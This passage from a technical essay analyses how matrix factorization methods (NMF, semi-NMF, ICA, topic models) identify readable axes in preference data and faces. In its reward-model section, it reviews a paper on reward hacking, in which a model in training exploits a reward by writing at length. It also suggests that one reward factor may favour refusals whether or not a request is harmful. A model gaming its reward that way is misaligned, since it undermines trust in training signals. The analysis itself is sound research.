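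Lee and Seung prove that these updates never increase the error. In practice both factors are unknown, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, warn that for closely related update rules, an error that never rises does not guarantee that the program has reached a stationary point.

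Forbidding subtraction tends to produce parts because it limits how zeros can be reproduced. SVD rebuilt A's indifference to pair 2 as 1 − 1. In NMF, a zero has to be a sum of non-negative products, so every product must be zero. Any axis on which A has a positive weight must therefore have a zero loading on pair 2. Zeros in the table force zeros in the factors in this way, which narrows the axes to sets of judgments that go together. The constraint rules out much less in a table with few zeros. Lee and Seung made the method famous by using it to split images of faces into parts.

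### Why brevity and warmth are the only solution

The rotation ambiguity allowed us to replace W with WR and H with R⁻¹H for any invertible R. Non-negativity removes almost all of that freedom in the toy example. We write R = [a b; c d].

A's weights on brevity and warmth are (1, 0) and B's are (0, 1), so their new weights are the rows of R, (a, b) and (c, d). None of the four entries can be negative. Pair 1 loads only on brevity and pair 2 only on warmth, each with a loading of 2, so their new loadings are twice the columns of

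R⁻¹ = [d −b; −c a] / (ad − bc)

The entries of R⁻¹ can't be negative either. If ad − bc is positive, b and c must be zero, and R only rescales the axes. If ad − bc is negative, a and d must be zero, and R swaps the axes and rescales them. Every exact factorization of M with two axes comes from some R, so brevity and warmth are the only possible axes, apart from their order and scale.

The proof relies on two people who each hold only one taste and two pairs that each test only one. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) shows more generally that a solution with two axes is unique exactly when, in both factors, each axis has at least one positive entry where the other has a zero.

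The earlier crowd, in which 95 people share C's preferences and five share A's, breaks this rule because nobody in it values only warmth. NMF still finds the brevity axis, but the other axis could be warmth, (0, 2, 2), C's whole profile, (2, 2, 4), or anything in between.

With more than two axes, the solution is unique if each axis has a person who values only that axis and a pair that tests only that axis. Donoho and Stodden introduced this condition to the field as separability. Gillis and Rajkó consider it rather strong and say that most datasets do not satisfy it. A weaker condition is also sufficient, but checking it is computationally intractable in general.

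Widely shared tastes cause a further problem. Suppose everyone who values formatting also values accuracy. NMF can then subtract a small multiple of people's formatting weights from their accuracy weights and add the same multiple of the accuracy loadings to the formatting axis. The table stays the same and no number becomes negative. The data therefore don't determine how much each person values accuracy, and the axis that an auditor labels "formatting" may contain some accuracy.

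### An annotator who dislikes warmth

Annotator D likes brevity and dislikes warmth, with log-odds of (2, −2, 0). Once D is added to the data, NMF no longer applies directly, because it requires non-negative entries.

Swapping the order of the responses in pair 2 changes D's entry to 2 but also changes the entries of B and C to −2, so the table still has negative entries. Reordering can make a table of log-odds non-negative only if annotators never disagree about which response in a pair is better. NMF therefore can't be applied directly to tables that contain such disagreements, and explaining them is a main reason to factor the table.

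A table of raw choices contains only zeros and ones, so NMF will run on it. But a zero in that table means the annotator preferred the other response, whereas in a table of log-odds it means indifference. The contributions from the axes would also add up to probabilities instead of log-odds.

A common remedy is to split each column into positive and negative parts. Only pair 2 has a negative entry, so the split adds one column.

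| | Shorter (pair 1) | Warmer (pair 2) | Colder (pair 2) | Shorter and warmer (pair 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Before the split, two axes were enough because D's row was brevity minus warmth. The split table has rank three, so it needs at least three axes. NMF returns brevity, warmth and D's own row, which mixes a preference for the shorter response in pair 1 with a preference for the colder one in pair 2.

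Pair 3 prevents NMF from adding a separate coldness axis and representing D as valuing both brevity and coldness. On that pair, D's liking for brevity favours the first response by 2 and D's dislike of warmth favours the second by 2, so D's entry is zero. Non-negative terms can sum to zero only if each is zero. Since brevity loads on pair 3, D must have no weight on it, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that D doesn't care about brevity. Refitting would not reveal the mistake, because the three axes are again the only solution.

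### Allowing one factor to be negative

Semi-NMF requires only one of the two factors to be non-negative. Gillis and Kumar prove that it needs at most one more axis than an unconstrained factorization. For preference data, the important choice is which factor may contain negative numbers.

| Remedy | Axes | How it describes D |
|---|---|---|
| Split the table | Brevity; warmth; D's row | D's row only |
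| Non-negative weights, signed loadings | Warmth; D's row | D's row only |
| The same, with an extra opposite axis | Brevity; warmth; the reverse of both | 2 × brevity + 1 × the reverse of both |
| Non-negative loadings, signed weights | Brevity; warmth | 1 × brevity − 1 × warmth |

All four remedies reproduce the data exactly. On the second line, A's row is the sum of warmth and D's row, since (0, 2, 2) + (2, −2, 0) = (2, 0, 2). This makes A seem to value warmth, although A is indifferent to it. The third line follows the construction in Gillis and Kumar's proof. Its description of D is correct but hard to read. Luo and colleagues' pairs of positive and negative heads serve a similar purpose.

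Only the last line describes D the way a person would. Gillis and Kumar give an example matrix with loadings proportional to those of brevity and warmth. Its rows correspond to someone who dislikes brevity, someone who dislikes warmth and someone who likes both. The matrix needs two axes if the loadings must be non-negative, and three if the weights must be non-negative.

Allowing negative weights breaks the half of the uniqueness proof that required A's and B's weights to be non-negative. The axes could then also be (2, 2, 4) and warmth, with weights of 1 and −1 for A. Preferring sparse solutions rules out this pair, because it needs 11 non-zero numbers across the two factors, while brevity and warmth need ten. Sparsity alone is not enough, since brevity and D's row also need only ten. D's row contains a −2, so it cannot be an axis if loadings must be non-negative. Sparsity and non-negative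 loadings together therefore pick out brevity and warmth.

This remedy fails when a pair involves a trade-off. If the first response is shorter but colder, the pair's loadings are 2 on brevity and −2 on warmth, and swapping the responses still leaves one loading negative. One solution is to require non-negative loadings for single responses instead of pairs. The shorter response then loads 2 on brevity and 0 on warmth, the other loads 0 on brevity and 2 on warmth, and only their difference contains a negative number.

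Researchers who study the inside of language models have faced a similar choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that ordinary NMF doesn't suit a network's activations, which can be negative, so most work uses semi-NMF. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes a related difficulty. Steering vectors, which researchers obtain by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, can have meaningful negative components along an autoencoder's features.

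*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) gives the best evidence that semi-NMF can produce usable axes. Shafran, Geiger and Geva factored the activations of three language models into features and non-negative amounts of each feature at each word. Each feature is a signed combination of a small group of neurons. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to sentences a language model wrote to fit their labels than to neutral sentences.

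Shafran and colleagues then amplified features while the models wrote text, and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the label and how fluent it was. The features beat those from sparse autoencoders at every layer tested and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled example sentences. However, because some features suppress a concept, they tried each feature with both signs and kept the best result, so a feature's sign did not reliably show which way it would steer. They tested fewer than 500 features at a time, and the features tracked concepts such as days of the week, not preferences.

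### The Bayesian Non-Negative Reward Model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, apply non-negativity to single responses. Reward hacking happens when a language model in training finds responses that score well without being good, for instance by writing at length. Duan and colleagues blame it partly on reward models that mix many features into one score. Their Bayesian Non-Negative Reward Model computes the score as

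r = θᵀΦ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

The vector θ holds a response's activations on 1,024 factors, and Φ holds the factors' weights, which are the same for every response and annotator. All these numbers are zero or more. The rewards then enter the usual Bradley-Terry formula.

The model is Bayesian because it learns a probability distribution for each activation and weight instead of a single value. Its priors are gamma distributions, which cover only non-negative numbers. Training uses Gamma(1, 1), whose density, e^(−x), is highest near zero. The negative logarithm of this density is x, so in a simpler fit that looked only for the most probable values, the prior would act like the penalty on absolute values in dictionary learning.

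Computing the exact distributions after seeing the data is intractable, so Duan and colleagues approximate them with Weibull distributions. For each response, a network reads the language model's internal representation and outputs a shape k and a scale λ for every factor. The model then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets

θ = λ(−ln(1 − u))^(1/k)

All the randomness is in u, so we can compute during training how a small change in k or λ would change the reward. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (Hu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach for classifying images. They explain that sampling directly from a gamma distribution makes training noisy, while a Weibull distribution has a similar shape and is easier to optimise. As k grows without limit, the distribution shrinks to a single value and the layer becomes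 ordinary NMF.

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for moving away from the priors. The penalty had a weight of only 0.00001 in the best setting, so much of the sparsity probably comes from the ReLU that sets the scale λ, which can make it exactly zero.

### Accuracy and the influence of length

The table shows accuracy after training on 40,000 comparisons from a dataset called Unified Feedback. The other three tests use data from elsewhere.

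| Test | Gemma 2B, Bradley-Terry | Gemma 2B, non-negative | Gemma 2 2B, Bradley-Terry | Gemma 2 2B, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 68.8% | 74.2% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 75.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 79.7% |

The gains are consistent, but non-negativity may not be their only cause. The new model also adds random sampling and a different output layer, and Duan and colleagues trained it with a learning rate five times that of the baselines. InfoRM, a rival method that filters irrelevant information out of the representation, scored nearly as high on RewardBench, at 71.2% and 79.2%. When Duan and colleagues refined a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters, its RewardBench score rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%.

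The non-negative model's rewards were much less correlated with response length than the Bradley-Terry model's, although it was not trained to ignore length. On the hard part of RM-Bench, another test for reward models, the worse response in each pair is longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward on these responses was 0.488 for the Bradley-Terry model and 0.123 for the non-negative one. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains a reward model specifically to ignore length, and its correlation fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. But that experiment used a larger model and different training data, so the figures are not directly comparable.

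The weaker correlation improved accuracy on the same pairs only slightly. The Bradley-Terry model chose the better response in 33.6% of them and the non-negative model in about 36.3%, a gain of 2.7 points. Guessing would give 50%. The non-negative model therefore still prefers the longer, better-formatted and worse response in most of these pairs. Its accuracy rose more on the easy pairs, by 6.5 points.

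### Training language models on the reward

Duan and colleagues also used the 8-billion-parameter version to train two language models by reinforcement learning, on 20,000 prompts each. One was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the other was a Llama 3 8B model that had been trained on examples of following instructions but not yet on preferences. The table gives their scores on eight standard tests before and after this training.

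| Test | Llama 3.1, before | Llama 3.1, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.93 | 82.49 | 74.83 | 77.10 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 77.21 | 74.66 | 72.51 | 60.68 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.83 | 78.20 | 44.92 | 52.41 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.31 | 70.72 | 54.45 | 57.51 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 66.50 | 83.31 | 79.21 | 75.68 |
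| BBH (reasoning) | 64.52 | 67.72 | 61.20 | 55.71 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.12 | 70.73 | 60.98 | 64.63 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 32.64 | 71.99 | 48.53 | 54.30 |
| Average, recomputed | 67.51 | 74.98 | 62.08 | 62.25 |

Duan and colleagues report larger average gains, of 12.15 and 6.57 points. Their averages after training match the averages of the eight rows, but their averages before training, 62.83 and 55.68, do not. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports the same pre-training averages over nine tests, the ninth being ProcessBench, on which the untrained models scored only 25.39 and 4.46. On the same eight tests before and after training, the gains are 7.47 and 0.17 points.

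Most of the remaining gain for Llama 3.1 comes from TriviaQA, where the score rises by 39 points. Without that test, the average gain is 2.9 points. Training on preferences is unlikely to teach a model so many new facts, so the jump on TriviaQA probably reflects a change in how the model presents its answers. On Llama 3, four of the five rival methods that Duan and colleagues list have higher averages over the eight tests than their own.

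Direct comparisons of responses are more favourable. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the newly trained Llama 3.1 beat the original on 50% of a set of difficult prompts, lost on 22% and tied on the rest. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model produced each one. On average, they preferred the new model's answer 51% of the time and the original's 31%. These results suggest that the reward as a whole is useful, but they don't test steering with a single axis, because nobody changed the weight of one factor and measured the effect.

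### What the factors mean

Duan and colleagues argue that the factors make the reward interpretable. To label the 20 factors with the largest weights, they gave GPT-5 the responses that activated each one most strongly and asked it for a name and an explanation. This is an easier naming test than the one used by Movva and colleagues, who also checked each description against 300 new pairs.

The published examples raise doubts about the labels. Factor 343 has a weight of 0.0302, and one response that strongly activates it is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. GPT-5 labelled the factor "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply". But activations and weights are never negative, so the factor can only raise a response's reward. Elsewhere in the paper, Duan and colleagues group it with safe refusals and polite suggestions of alternatives. It may reward refusals whether or not the request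 is harmful. Factor 491 rewards numbered steps, lists and clear headings, the kind of formatting preference that the model was meant to downplay.

The model's size also makes it hard to audit. The strongest activation reported for factor 343 is 0.97, which adds 0.97 × 0.0302 ≈ 0.03 to the reward. That would raise the probability of a choice from 50% to 50.7%. Unless other factors reach much higher activations, a clear preference must be the sum of many small contributions, and an auditor who reads 20 of the 1,024 labels will miss most of them.

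Duan and colleagues also claim a mathematical guarantee that the factors are unique up to order and scale, citing Gillis and Rajkó. The theorems they rely on require the rank of the table to equal the number of factors. Their table is a single column of rewards, which has rank one, but their model has 1,024 factors. A reward of 3 could come from two factors contributing 1 and 2, the same two contributing 2 and 1, or one of them contributing all 3. The image classifier of Hu and colleagues had one column of weights per class, which constrains the factors more.

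As further evidence, Duan and colleagues grouped the factors from five fits by the meaning of their labels and reported that seven families of factors appeared in every fit. But their table shows only four of the seven in all five fits. In one fit, they count factor 823 as both a safe refusal and compliance with an unsafe request.

Non-negativity also limits how the model can represent faults. Since only differences in reward matter, a penalty for insults is equivalent to a bonus for not insulting. Using a bonus in place of a penalty works well for qualities like length, where disliking long answers is the same as liking short ones. But if one response in 100 contains an insult, a "no insults" factor has to be active on the other 99, while the priors favour activations near zero. Such a factor would also be hard to label, because its top examples would be ordinary answers with nothing else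 in common.

Finally, the model does not use annotators' identities, so it cannot represent the disagreement between B and D. Both would share one set of weights, in which a bonus for warmth and a bonus for coldness could largely cancel. Giving each annotator separate weights would help, but if those weights also had to be non-negative, as in a method called LoRe, D would still need a coldness axis. With signed weights, B and D could share one warmth axis, with a weight of 1 for B and −1 for D.

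## What face images show about components and parts

Researchers used photographs of faces to study when components match meaningful parts long before anyone factored preferences between chatbot answers. Faces suit this question because each component of a table of photographs is itself a picture, so anyone can see whether it shows a nose or a blurry whole face. An axis of a preference table can't be viewed this way, so people have to name it from examples.

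Each row of the table lists the brightness of every pixel in one photograph. The table has the same layout as the annotator-by-judgment matrix, with photographs in place of annotators and pixels in place of compared pairs. In the factorization M = WH, each row of H is a component with one loading per pixel, and each row of W lists how much of each component one face contains.

### Eigenfaces

Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, used PCA on such a table to recognise people. A photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 numbers, so MᵀM would have 16,384 rows and columns. They instead found the eigenvectors of MMᵀ, which has one row and column per photograph (16 for their 16 people), and converted them into components. The same shortcut works for any preference table with many more columns than rows.

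Turk and Pentland called the components eigenfaces. Each one looks like "a sort of ghostly face" that departs from plain grey wherever the training faces differ. They point out that eigenfaces don't necessarily correspond to eyes, ears or noses. Recognition worked without this correspondence because their program computed a new photograph's weights on seven eigenfaces and found the known person with the closest weights.

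They tested it on about 2,500 photographs of the 16 people. It named the right person 96% of the time when the lighting differed from the training photographs, 85% when the orientation of the head differed, and 64% when its size differed. Enlarging a head moves the nose to different pixels, and so to different columns of the table. PCA treats each column as the same variable in every row, even if it holds part of the nose in one photograph and part of the cheek in another.

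Many images that look nothing like a face have the same seven weights as a real face. Turk and Pentland therefore measured how far each image was from its reconstruction. The distances were 29.8 and 58.5 for two training photographs but 5,217.4 for an image that wasn't a face. Similarly, if a reward is built from a few axes, an odd response can get the same scores as an ordinary one. An auditor could check for this by measuring how much of the response's embedding the axes reproduce.

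### Lee and Seung's experiment

In 1999, Lee and Seung compared PCA, NMF and vector quantization, a method that sorts faces into types. They used 2,429 frontal photographs of 19 by 19 pixels and gave each method 49 components. The two NMF factors together hold about a sixth as many numbers as the table, so the components can only summarise the faces.

| Method | How it rebuilds a face | What the components look like |
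|---|---|---|
| Vector quantization | Uses exactly one component | Typical whole faces |
| PCA | Adds and subtracts any amount of each component | Ghostly whole faces, some of them distorted |
| NMF | Adds components and never subtracts | Mouths, noses and other parts, in several positions and shapes |

Lee and Seung attributed NMF's parts to its ban on subtraction. A PCA component can cover the whole face because other components cancel whatever doesn't belong. An NMF component that contained both a broad nose and a wide mouth would be useless for a face with only one of them, since nothing could subtract the other. NMF components therefore tend to shrink to groups of pixels that are bright together. Most loadings were zero, and each face was built from only some of the parts.

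The way Lee and Seung prepared the photographs probably helped too. They aligned the faces by hand and rescaled each photograph so that its brightness had a mean and standard deviation of 0.25. They then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Every pixel more than one standard deviation darker than the mean became exactly zero, which would be about 16% of the pixels if brightness followed a bell curve. As in the toy example, these zeros would have helped NMF find parts.

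The evidence that NMF had found parts was the pictures themselves, which readers could judge by eye. Lee and Seung warned that non-negativity might not be enough for NMF to find parts in objects photographed from very different angles or objects with many moving joints.

### Faces that did not split into parts

NMF also failed to find parts in some ordinary face images. Li, Hou and colleagues (2001), in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, found that it returned components spread over the whole face on a collection called ORL. They added a constraint that pushes components towards small regions, and reported advantages over both ordinary NMF and PCA in representing and recognising faces. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, repeated the ORL experiment with ordinary NMF and got the same result, but also reproduced the parts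 that Lee and Seung had found in their own photographs.

The usual explanation is that the ORL faces were less well aligned. If the nose falls on different pixels in different photographs, no fixed group of pixels represents it, and a component can only capture broad patterns of light and dark. Hoyer did not run a test that varied only the alignment, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

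Hoyer's remedy was to set the sparseness of the components directly. For a list x of n numbers, he defined

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

Hoyer's sparseness measure is 0 if all the numbers in a component are the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. In the toy example, brevity, (2, 0, 2), scores 0.43 and "brevity plus warmth", (1, 1, 2), scores 0.14. After every step of the fit, Hoyer's program moves each component to the nearest non-negative one with the required sparseness. On the ORL face images, parts appeared at sparseness settings from 0.5 to 0.75, and the exact value made little difference.

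On Lee and Seung's photographs, setting the sparseness of the components to 0.8 gave parts, while 0.2 gave whole faces. Requiring sparse weights instead also gave whole faces, because each face then had to be built from very few components. Finding parts is therefore weak evidence that the data consist of parts, since the analyst may have chosen a setting that favors small components.

Hoyer's other experiment is relevant to the problem of dislikes. He took small patches of natural photographs, in which contrast can be positive or negative, and split each value into a positive and a negative channel, much like splitting annotator D's dislike of warmth into a separate column. Ordinary NMF then returned round blobs, although edges and lines are widely considered the best simple features for such images. NMF returned edges and lines when Hoyer required the weights, but not the components, to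 be sparse. Splitting a signed table therefore made NMF possible, but getting useful components required a further assumption, different from the one that worked for faces.

He gives a medical example of how to choose. Most diseases are rare, yet each can cause many symptoms, so a doctor should expect the weights on patients to be sparse, but not the lists of symptoms.

### When NMF has to find the parts

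Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, looked for conditions under which the answer doesn't depend on the program. They first show that NMF has many solutions if every pixel in every picture is at least slightly bright. One can then add a little uniform brightness to each component, or take some away, and adjust the weights without making any number negative. They go on to prove a uniqueness theorem for collections of pictures that follow three rules:

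- Each picture is a sum of parts, with each part in one of several positions.
- Every part in every position has at least one pixel of its own, which is bright only when that part is in that position.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

To test the theorem, they drew a stick figure called the swimmer, with a torso and four limbs. Each limb can take four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 pictures. Lee and Seung's NMF program found all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several limb components.

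The torso doesn't satisfy the rules because it is in every picture. Each limb has four components, one for each position, and each picture contains exactly one of them. Adding the torso to all four components for one limb therefore puts one torso in every picture. The same could be done with any of the four limbs, or the torso could be split among them, and nothing in the pictures favors one of these solutions over another.

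Donoho and Stodden slightly overstate their result when they conclude that any non-negative factorization with the right number of components must recover the parts. If a figure has two limbs that can each take two positions, there are four limb positions and four possible pictures. NMF with four components can return those pictures unchanged instead of the parts, even though the collection follows all three rules. This can't happen with the swimmer images because 16 components can't store 256 pictures.

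### Recognition rates and independence

ICA can impose independence on either factor of the table, and on faces this choice determines whether it finds parts. Bartlett, Movellan and Sejnowski (2002), in *Face Recognition by Independent Component Analysis*, tried both versions on photographs of 425 people.

If ICA makes the components independent, a pixel's brightness in one component doesn't help predict its brightness in another. Bartlett and colleagues found that these components were small regions that resembled facial features, but each face needed a mixture of many of them. If ICA instead makes the weights independent across faces, the components are whole faces and each photograph has large weights on only a few. The worked example with four annotators used this second version. Lee and Seung had argued that making the weights independent is a poor way to find parts, because the parts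 of a face tend to occur together.

The table shows how often a program matched a new photograph to the right person, with 85 components for each method.

| New photograph | PCA | ICA, independent components | ICA, independent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, different expression | 85% | 87% | 85% |
| Different day, same expression | 56% | 62% | 76% |
| Different day, different expression | 44% | 58% | 56% |

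Both versions of ICA did better than PCA on photographs from another day, but neither was always the best. They also made different mistakes. In a run with 200 components, they named the same person in 400 of 500 test photographs, and 99.8% of those answers were right. Adding their similarity scores raised accuracy on the three rows to 91.0%, 88.9% and 81.0%.

Other researchers had reported that PCA was better than ICA, or that there was no difference. In *Recognizing faces with PCA and ICA*, Draper, Baek and colleagues (2003) traced much of the contradiction to the task and to how each study measured the distance between two faces. Their whole-face task was to match 2,345 photographs to a gallery of 1,196 people. Their second task, which involved small regions of the face, was to identify which of six upper-face movements a person was making. The table shows PCA with its best distance measure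 on each task.

| Task | PCA | ICA, independent components | ICA, independent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the person | 57.3% | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| Identifying the movement | 85.0% | 88.1% | 75.9% |

Whole-face components were better for recognizing identity, and local components were better for recognizing movements. Draper and colleagues expected this, since a raised eyebrow changes only a small region. (Their abstract names the wrong version of ICA for movements, contradicting their results.) The ranking for identity was the same across ten random sets of training photographs. The evidence on movements is weaker, because local components correctly classified only about 12 more images than PCA did, out of 400 images of just 20 people. Draper and colleagues say they can't predict which method will work best in a new field.

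These rates are weaker evidence about the components than they seem. After whitening, ICA does little more than rotate the axes, and a rotation doesn't change the distance or angle between two faces. A program that compares faces by distance or angle should therefore do about equally well with whitened PCA and with ICA. Draper and colleagues' figures fit this. ICA with independent weights identified 55.3% of people using ordinary straight-line distance, and PCA identified 56.2% using a distance measure that has the same effect as whitening.

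In *Constructing PCA Baseline Algorithms to Reevaluate ICA-Based Face-Recognition Performance*, Yang, Zhang and Yang (2007) gave PCA the same centring and whitening that each version of ICA uses. They found no significant difference between PCA and ICA on three collections of faces, so ICA's advantage in earlier studies probably came from this preparation and not from independence. Recognition rates share a weakness with held-out accuracy on preference data, because both depend mostly on the space that the axes span rather than on the individual axes.

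The choice of axes matters when a program keeps only some of them. Bartlett and colleagues ranked the components by how much their weights varied between people compared with between photographs of the same person, and kept the highest-ranked ones. For ICA with independent components, accuracy on photographs from a different day rose from 62% to 78% with the same expression and from 58% to 65% with a different one. This selection had little effect on PCA or on ICA with independent weights. An auditor who picks out a few reward axes and a developer who changes one similarly depend on useful information being concentrated in single axes.

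### What would correspond to a well-aligned face

These results apply to preferences only by analogy, because none of the experiments involved choices between texts. NMF found parts when the photographs were aligned, the parts combined only by addition, and they appeared in many combinations. Each of these three conditions has one counterpart among annotators and another among responses.

Photographs are aligned when each column holds the same point of the face in every row. Annotators would be aligned if they all judged a given pair of responses on the same quality, as all three people in the toy example judge pair 2 on warmth. Real annotators may read such a pair differently. If one person sees friendliness where another sees condescension, the column mixes two tastes. Alignment probably holds for plain differences such as length, and less often for tone.

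Responses would be aligned if a quality moved the embedding in the same direction whatever the prompt. That is plausible for bulleted lists but less so for caution, which might mean refusing to give a drug dose in one answer and mentioning an exception to a tax rule in another. Even a simple label may not correspond to one direction, since Eldagla and colleagues had two sets of texts about "repetition" whose directions partly opposed each other. Subtracting the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt should help, because it removes much of what they share. Draper and colleagues did something similar when they subtracted a person's neutral face from the same face in motion.

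Additivity is the condition least likely to hold. Among annotators, it fails as soon as one person dislikes what another likes, as B and D do with warmth. Among responses, it requires each quality to have the same value whatever else the response contains. But a joke that improves a restaurant tip can ruin a letter of condolence, and good formatting adds little to an answer with a dangerous mistake. Adding up qualities may work tolerably well within one kind of request but badly across all kinds.

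Annotators' tastes probably don't vary freely either, since age and politics shape many of them at once. Ten yes-or-no tastes have 1,024 possible combinations. Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators, or about 3.5 per combination, but if the tastes are correlated, many combinations will be rare or missing. NMF doesn't require every combination. Suppose the table has no noise and each taste has a pair that tests only that taste. The ten axes are then unique if, for each taste, there are nine people who lack it and whose mixtures of the other nine tastes are linearly independent, meaning that none of the nine mixtures is a weighted sum of the others. Real choices are noisy, so many more people would be necessary.

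The requirement that some people lack each taste is harder to meet. Almost everyone prefers correct answers, so accuracy will probably leave traces on other axes, as the swimmer's torso did. Subtracting the average annotator would remove a taste that everyone shares equally, but it would also create negative numbers, which NMF doesn't allow.

Researchers could make the qualities of responses vary freely by writing 16 versions of one answer, covering every combination of short or long, warm or cool, cautious or bold, and plain or formatted. People's choices between these versions would test whether a decomposition can recover the four known qualities, as the swimmer images tested whether NMF could recover known parts. If a method fails this test, there is little reason to trust the names of its axes on ordinary data.

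## What topic models show about readable components

A topic model is a program that sorts the vocabulary of a large text collection into themes such as sport or politics. Topics resemble reward axes more than face components do, because people have to work out what a topic means from examples. Since 2009, researchers have measured how often people succeed, and their test would need only small changes to work on preference data.

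A topic model starts from a matrix of word counts, with one row per document and one column per word. Documents replace annotators and words replace compared pairs, so in M = WH each row of H is a topic and each row of W lists how much of each topic a document contains.

### Topics with negative words

Latent semantic analysis, the oldest of these methods, applies SVD to the matrix. It worked well for matching documents to queries and for judging whether two words are synonyms. *Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) points out that comparing documents requires only the space that the topics span, which SVD recovers, but browsing a collection by theme requires the topics themselves.

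Suppose a sports article uses the words "goal", "league" and "win" once each, and a political article uses "vote", "senate" and "win" once each. A third article, about a footballer who runs for the senate, contains all the words of the other two. The two methods return these topics:

| Method | First topic | Second topic |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | goal, league, win | vote, senate, win |
| SVD | win (twice the loading), goal, league, vote, senate | goal, league, −vote, −senate |

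Each NMF topic is a list of words that go together. The second SVD topic is harder to read, because "−vote" doesn't correspond to anything in an article. The footballer's article has a weight of zero on this topic because its sport and political words cancel out, but a gardening article that uses none of the five words also has a weight of zero. Someone who read only the top of the list would call the topic "sport" and not realise that political words count against it.

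Probabilistic topic models avoid negative words by treating each topic as a probability distribution over words and each document as a mixture of topics:

P(word | document) = Σₖ P(topic k | document) × P(word | topic k)

In a topic model, an article that is half politics, a third sport and a sixth entertainment draws its words from those topics in those proportions. Probabilities can't be negative, so the model is a form of NMF in which each topic's loadings, and each document's weights, add up to 1. The best-known version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It adds an assumption about how the mixtures vary between documents.

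### Finding the word that doesn't belong

For years, researchers showed that topics were meaningful by printing a few good examples. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) replaced the examples with two tests.

In the word-intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people can't pick it out just because it is rare. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. Most people quickly spot "apple" among "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow". If the five words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and they find the intruder about 17% of the time.

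The topic-intrusion test checks whether a model's topics fit its documents. A person reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's main topics, and the person has to pick the one that isn't.

Chang and colleagues used 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia. They removed proper nouns because early trials required too much encyclopaedic knowledge. They fitted three models to each collection: LDA, an older method called pLSI, and the correlated topic model, which lets topics occur together. Each model had 50, 100 or 150 topics. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the tests in sets of ten, with eight people completing each set.

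The results separated good topics from bad ones. People easily found the intruder in a topic with the words "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting". In another topic, "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the model's main words for the topic.

Chang and colleagues also computed held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the words of documents it hasn't seen. For preference data, the counterpart is held-out accuracy. The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best but did worst on both human tests. Across all the fitted models, those with higher likelihood tended to have less readable topics, partly because adding topics improved prediction but made the topics too narrow.

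This is good evidence that likelihood does not measure readability, but weaker evidence that better prediction makes topics worse. There were only 18 fits, and the correlated model had the highest likelihood in just three of the six comparisons between models. Its word-intrusion questions may also have been harder because, as Chang and colleagues note, an intruder can seem to belong if it comes from a topic that often occurs with the one being tested.

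Rotating the reward axes doesn't change a model's predictions, so we can't use held-out accuracy to choose between rotations. The topic-model results suggest that even when models make different predictions, choosing the most accurate one may give less readable axes.

### Coherence scores

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula to replace them. The usual choice is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often two words, a and b, occur close together:

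NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / (−log P(a, b))

P(a) is the share of short stretches of text, typically ten words long, that contain the word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If two words each occur in 1% of stretches and are independent, both appear in 0.01% of stretches and the pair scores 0. If both appear in 0.5%, the pair scores 0.74. The maximum is 1, for words that only occur together. A topic's coherence score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

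Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and claimed better coherence. None of the papers included a systematic human evaluation of the topics. The evidence that NPMI, an automated measure of coherence, matches human judgments came from older models.

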